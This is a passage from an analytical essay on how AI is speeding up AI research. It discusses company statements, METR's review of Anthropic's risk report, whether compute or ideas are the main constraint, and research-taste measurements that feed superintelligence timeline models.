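On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Faisal (2026) summarises the interview in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from 13 October, after the period covered by the October report, and AI's contribution may have grown in that time. However, faster releases do not show that capabilities are growing faster, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure to replace the one in the October report. That report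 deserves more weight as a measurement, though it is less recent.

### What outsiders cannot see

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They warn that outsiders who infer this acceleration from indirect signs will get far less reliable results than AI companies.

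Even METR could publish only part of what it saw, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusion but cannot check which new methods contributed to the speed-up, or whether a person or a model thought of them.

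METR's access affected its conclusions. In August, Anthropic published its own assessment of the risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The most important models are also often unreleased. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in capability and no lasting acceleration.

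Of the 20 researchers in the interview study who gave a clear answer, half had expected this secrecy. They thought companies would keep models that can do AI research for their own use, most commonly because a release would help competitors. A fifth expected a public release. Companies do have a financial reason to release these models, since they need revenue and investors. But a company can sell a model without publishing the method used to train it, and a forecaster who counts published discoveries will then miss the ones that shorten timelines most.

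### Whether compute or ideas limit discovery

How much automated researchers could speed up AI progress depends on whether the main limit is good ideas or compute for experiments. If ideas are the limit, a million automated researchers could speed up progress greatly with the same chips. But new ideas have to be tested, so if compute is the limit, they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

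A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let s be the share of the work that AI does not speed up, such as waiting for training runs, and let AI make the rest u times as fast. Then

overall speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/u)

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If u, the speed-up on work that AI helps with, really is 12 and overall progress has doubled, then s, the share of work that AI does not speed up, must be about 45%. Even infinitely fast AI assistance would then make progress only 2.2 times as fast as it was without AI. But people are often poor judges of their own productivity. If u is actually 3, then s is 25% and infinitely fast assistance could make progress four times as fast. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about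 programming, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If half of the necessary work is not programming, and neither kind of work can substitute for the other, even instant programming can at most double the output.

Several findings support the view that compute is the tighter limit. Small-scale tests can miss ideas that, like the transformer, save far more compute in large models than in small ones. In 2026, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute, suggesting they found compute somewhat harder to replace than colleagues. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that compute could become a more important constraint as AI removes others.

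METR's assessment is the main evidence on the other side. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, and METR found no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop further gains in the next twelve months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

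Better judgement can partly make up for a lack of compute. A researcher with a multiplier of 2 needs half the computing time to reach the same result, so the laboratory can run twice as many projects in sequence on the same hardware. A model may also skip an experiment if it can predict the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible, given the random variation between runs. At the current pace, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

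It is still unclear whether judgement can replace compute when a method needs a very large training run, because TasteVal used one processor and tasks that gave quick feedback. The interviewee's milestone required the AI to verify its new paradigm at scale, and no model can do that by reasoning alone. Compute therefore probably makes it harder to confirm major ideas than to find small ones.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the earlier formula, k would then be between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would make an improvement only 11 to 25% larger in the end. METR's finding does not directly contradict this, because AI could double the pace of research and still fail to start an explosion if each further improvement becomes harder to find.

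### How the AI Futures Model uses research taste

The AI Futures Model, a timeline model that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, depends heavily on research taste, which is how much a laboratory's researchers learn from each experiment. It treats progress as taste multiplied by the number of experiments the laboratory can run. The model assigns the best human researchers about 3.7 times the taste of a typical one and averages taste across the laboratory. The average may understate the influence of the best researchers, who also decide what others work on.

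An AI's taste improves as it becomes more capable, so the model needs an estimate of how much taste improves for each unit of general capability. If the improvement is large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new methods, each advance takes less time than the last, even with a fixed amount of compute. The modellers call this a "taste-only singularity".

Jaffe and Sherburn's results give two very different rates. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled for every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since then it has doubled every 4.6 points. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each ten-point advance requires three times as much research as the previous one:

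| | Earlier rate | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in taste over ten points | 1.6 times | 4.5 times |
| Growth in the research required | 3 times | 3 times |
| Time for each advance compared with the last | 1.9 times as long | 0.66 times as long |

At the earlier rate, progress slows down. At the recent rate, if the first advance takes a year, the second takes about eight months and the third about five, and an infinite number of advances would fit into three years. Real progress would reach some limit long before then, but the example shows that changing one input can turn a slowdown into explosive growth.

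When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent rate into the actual model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at virtually every cognitive task) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that taste improves with capability at the same rate in a leading laboratory as on eight small tasks.

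The recent rate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. It is based on less than a year of models, and TasteVal does not measure how well models choose which problems to work on. If that ability improves more slowly, the revised date is too early. The date could also be too late, because AI companies may not yet have trained their models specifically for research taste, and gains could be faster if they do.
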